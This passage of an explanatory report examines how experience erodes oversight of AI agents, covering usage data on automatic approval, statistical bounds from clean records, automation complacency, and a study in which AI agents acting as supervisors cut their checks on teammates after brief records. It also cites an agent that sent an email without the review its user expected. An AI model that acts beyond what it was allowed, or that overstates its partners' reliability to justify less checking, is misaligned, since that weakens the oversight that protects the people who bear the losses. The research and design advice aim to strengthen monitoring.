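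The other explanation is habit. In Anthropic's later test with planted commands, people stopped fewer dangerous commands as the approval prompts accumulated, although they had seen no evidence that the agent was safe. The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it looks. Users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent in only 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The automatic approval and interruption rates are both averages over all sessions, so the extra interruptions may not have come from the sessions on automatic approval. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

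The users with 750 sessions may also be unusual. The study covers accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so these users must have averaged about five sessions a day. Some may have been comfortable with automatic approval from the start.

These data don't show how many failures users missed, so they can't be used to tell skill from habit. Researchers could test for the difference by planting errors in the agent's work. If experienced users have become better supervisors, they should catch at least as many of these errors while the agent runs freely as new users catch by approving each action.

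### What 750 sessions can establish

A user who checked all 750 sessions and found no serious failure could rule out failure rates above about 0.4% per session, with 95% confidence. That limit may be low enough for code that automated tests will check before anyone uses it. It is a poor basis for giving an agent access to a live database, because at that rate a user with five sessions a day could lose the database about once every 50 working days.

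Most users have weaker evidence than this. If 30% of the sessions ran on automatic approval and the user never reviewed them, only 525 count, and the bound rises to 0.6%. If the user also caught only 13.6% of failures, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the bound rises to 4.2%. New users have even weaker evidence, since 50 clean sessions can't rule out a failure rate of 5%. Yet people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval a fifth of the time.

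Anthropic believes that people give Claude less freedom than it can handle. It cites an estimate by METR that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. By comparison, only one in a thousand of Claude's turns lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable, since one measures a task's difficulty and the other the agent's running time. A 50% success rate is also a good reason to let an agent attempt a task, but someone still needs to check the result.

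The longest turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that they grew partly because users built trust, set more ambitious tasks and got a better product. That is plausible, but if users' trust had closely tracked reliability, it would probably have changed more sharply when the model changed.

People also supervise harder work less. Among companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and complex tasks may come from more experienced users. Still, errors are often hardest to spot in the work that people supervise least.

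### Why experience misleads about rare failures

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students a series of choices between gambles. In one, they could accept a sure loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Some students read these odds. Others saw two unlabelled buttons, which they could press as often as they liked to see the outcomes before choosing one for real. Among those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had only their own experience.

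The invoice company's clerk has a similar choice. A review always costs $2, and skipping it carries perhaps a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $20,000.

One reason for the difference is that the students stopped looking too soon. They typically pressed the buttons 15 times, and across all the gambles, 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. All 12 students who had seen fewer 32-point losses than expected took that gamble, compared with six of the other 13. The students also gave more weight to what they had seen recently. The second half of a student's button presses predicted 75% of the final choices, and the first half only 59%.

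Some researchers attribute people's underweighting of rare events entirely to small samples. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people also underweight rare events they have seen. This matters to a principal because a longer record would correct a sampling problem but not a tendency to discount failures already seen.

Even the sampling problem takes a very long record to fix. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, consider a vaccine side effect that occurs in 2 of 10,000 children. A doctor would have to give 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing it at least once. If the invoice agent misdirects 1 payment in 10,000, two clerks in three would see no misdirected payments in their first 4,000 invoices, even if they caught every error. They might naturally conclude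 that the agent doesn't make this mistake.

After a bad experience, people can err the other way. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study in which young drivers who had been in a severe collision drove more carefully for at least two months, but risky driving rebounded in the third. A principal may likewise check everything after a failure, then relax because a few weeks have passed, even though that much error-free work can't show that a rare fault is gone.

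### Complacency with reliable automation

Experience also affects how closely people monitor a system. They tend to watch a reliable one less carefully and so miss its failures, which psychologists call "automation complacency". In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people do several flight-simulation tasks while an automated system handled one of them. After about 20 minutes, people whose system's reliability stayed constant, whether high or low, noticed far fewer of its failures than people whose system's reliability kept changing. Both groups did well when monitoring was their only task.

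An agent's reviewer usually has other work to do, and a good agent rarely changes its behaviour, so both conditions for complacency are met. A clean record can then lead the reviewer to check less carefully, which makes further clean results weaker evidence. Suppose the clerk's catch rate falls steadily from 80% to 40% over 30,000 clean invoices. The average is 60%, so the record rules out misdirection rates above 1 in 6,000. A company that still assumed 80% would wrongly conclude that it had ruled out rates above 1 in 8,000.

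### How early interactions shape later delegation

People also carry beliefs from one kind of work to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated assistant for three tasks in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. Each task had ten questions, and for each one participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's chance of getting the next question right.

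People whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, even though the tasks had little in common. Within a task, people adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' theorem required. Their estimates then largely determined whether they delegated. A principal who starts out impressed will therefore be slow to notice that an agent is poor, and a sceptical one will check a good agent for too long. At the invoice company, weeks of correct cost codes could make the clerk too confident about bank details. Participants in the experiment saw the assistant fail often and learned the truth immediately. Real principals have neither advantage, so they may adjust even more slowly.

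People may also become more willing to delegate without trusting the AI more. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 students judged an AI system's answers to seven questions about videos. After each question, they rated their trust and said whether, on a similar task, they would reject the AI's help, use it but verify the result, or delegate fully. With trust held constant, the odds of choosing an option that relied more on the AI rose by 22% with each question, while trust showed no such trend. This fits the habit explanation, but the students might equally have been tired or more familiar with the task. They were also only stating an intention, with nothing at stake. Most remained cautious, and in 79% of the cases where they reported high trust, they still wouldn't have delegated fully.

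Some actions make people cautious however well the agent has done so far. When Pochampally and colleagues had students use an agent that sent an email to a professor, all 20 named the lack of a confirmation step as a risk, though most thought the email was adequate. One had told the agent to send it but still expected it to wait for a review. The researchers call this "delegation regret" and suggest that people may carry over a general view of an agent's competence but decide separately what it is allowed to do. That is sensible, because a record of good drafts doesn't undo the harm of sending a wrong email.

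### When the principal is an AI system

An AI agent can act as a principal when it hands work to other agents and decides how much to check. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured this checking in a game for four agents. Each agent knows the answer to one of four puzzles, and the team escapes if any agent submits all four answers correctly. An agent starts with four coins and can spend one to check a teammate's puzzle. A wrong submission kills the agent that made it, and a round without any submission kills one agent at random.

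Three agents ran on the model under test. The fourth followed a script so that Chen could control when it was wrong. To separate trust from general caution, Chen compared each model with a copy that had no memory of earlier games.

| Model | Checks per game with no memory | With a partner that was always right | Reduction | After one failure in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 85% | 1.18 |
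| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 76% | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 8% | 5.17 |

The four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85% after very short records. One Opus agent wrote that eight games had "established a perfectly reliable coordination pattern", but eight clean games rule out only failure rates above 31%. Trusting early still paid off in this game, because checking was heavily penalized and hesitation was fatal. GPT-5.1 had the highest score in every condition. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which kept checking, had the lowest. In its games with an unreliable partner, 99% of its deaths came from rounds in which nobody submitted. A company can usually delay a payment for a day at little cost, so trusting an agent this early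 would work badly for it.

Trust returned more slowly than it formed. Models began checking a partner less within a few games if it made no failures, but after one early failure, most still checked more over the next ten games than they did with a partner that had never failed. Sonnet checked equally often on average in both cases. When a partner failed twice in a row, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at that partner, compared with 24% when the two failures came four games apart. Its total number of checks hardly changed, so it checked its other teammates less when the failures were consecutive.

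Chen ran only five to ten series of games per model and condition, the puzzles were simple arithmetic, and newer models may behave differently. But whoever is at the top of a chain of agents bears the loss, so they shouldn't let the supervising agent decide how much to check. If an AI reviewer at the invoice company cut its checks by three quarters, it would review 50 invoices a day instead of 200. The 30,000 reviews would then take 600 working days instead of 150, and a company that counted every invoice as reviewed would think it had four times as much evidence as it did.

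A separate program should therefore choose which work the supervising agent reviews and log each check. It should also give that agent the counts of successes and failures, since an agent that keeps only a summary of past work may retain a general impression of its partner instead of a record. Replacing the supervising model changes how much it checks and what it catches, so the company should measure both again. Chen recommends testing these tendencies before deployment, and warns that requiring agents to check as much as possible can leave them unable to act.

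### Showing the record with its bound

A principal can counter the effect of experience by showing people how often the agent could still fail. After 8,300 clean payments, a screen that displays "100% correct" encourages the clerk to think the risk is zero. If the clerk catches 80% of misdirected payments, the screen could instead show that the error rate might still be as high as 1 in 2,200, or about 23 misdirected payments a year. It should show cost codes and bank details separately, because people who gain confidence in an agent on one task extend it to others.

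The evidence for this is indirect. People who read the odds give rare losses more weight than people who learn from experience, but Hertwig and Wulff report that experience often overrides a description when people have both. A better display can also backfire. In a study by Chiatti and colleagues, students who could inspect and edit a diagram of what the AI had recognised in a video were more willing to delegate, but their delegation matched their trust no better. Before relying on the display, the company should therefore test whether it changes how much staff check and whether they catch more planted errors.

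### Fixing the rules before use

Before anyone uses the agent, the company should write down what record the agent needs to get more freedom and what will take that freedom away. This denies a bad agent extra chances to pass and makes the rules more likely to influence people. According to Hertwig and Wulff, a warning carries more weight at the start of a series of decisions than after a run of safe experiences, and safer behaviour at the start can become the default. A fixed rule also applies after a failure, when people are likely to overreact and then relax too soon.

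No study described here tested written promotion rules directly, and a rule can be too strict. Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action, because this slows the work without necessarily making it safer. Requiring approval only for certain types of action avoids much of that delay. In Anthropic's data from companies' own agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, so a rule covering only those would produce fewer than one request per hundred actions. Such a rule would also meet the main request of the students in Pochampally and colleagues' study, 15 of whom wanted better previews before the agent acted. Wanting previews doesn't mean they would read them carefully, but people probably pay more attention to rare requests.

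### Rotating reviewers

A new reviewer hasn't spent months seeing nothing go wrong. If a clerk's catch rate fell over the day as it did for Anthropic's testers, four people reviewing 50 invoices each would catch 17% of the failures, compared with 8% for one person reviewing all 200. This assumes each person starts fresh and the decline comes from repetition rather than from what people have learned about the agent.

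Rotation has the weakest support of these measures, and it could lower the catch rate if it replaces an experienced accounts clerk with someone from another department. Anthropic's study of expertise suggests that people who know the subject are better at helping an agent recover from problems. The company should rotate only people who know the work, give them short periods with no other task, and plant the same kinds of error for each. If the catch rate doesn't improve, it can go back to one clerk and spend the money on an automatic check.
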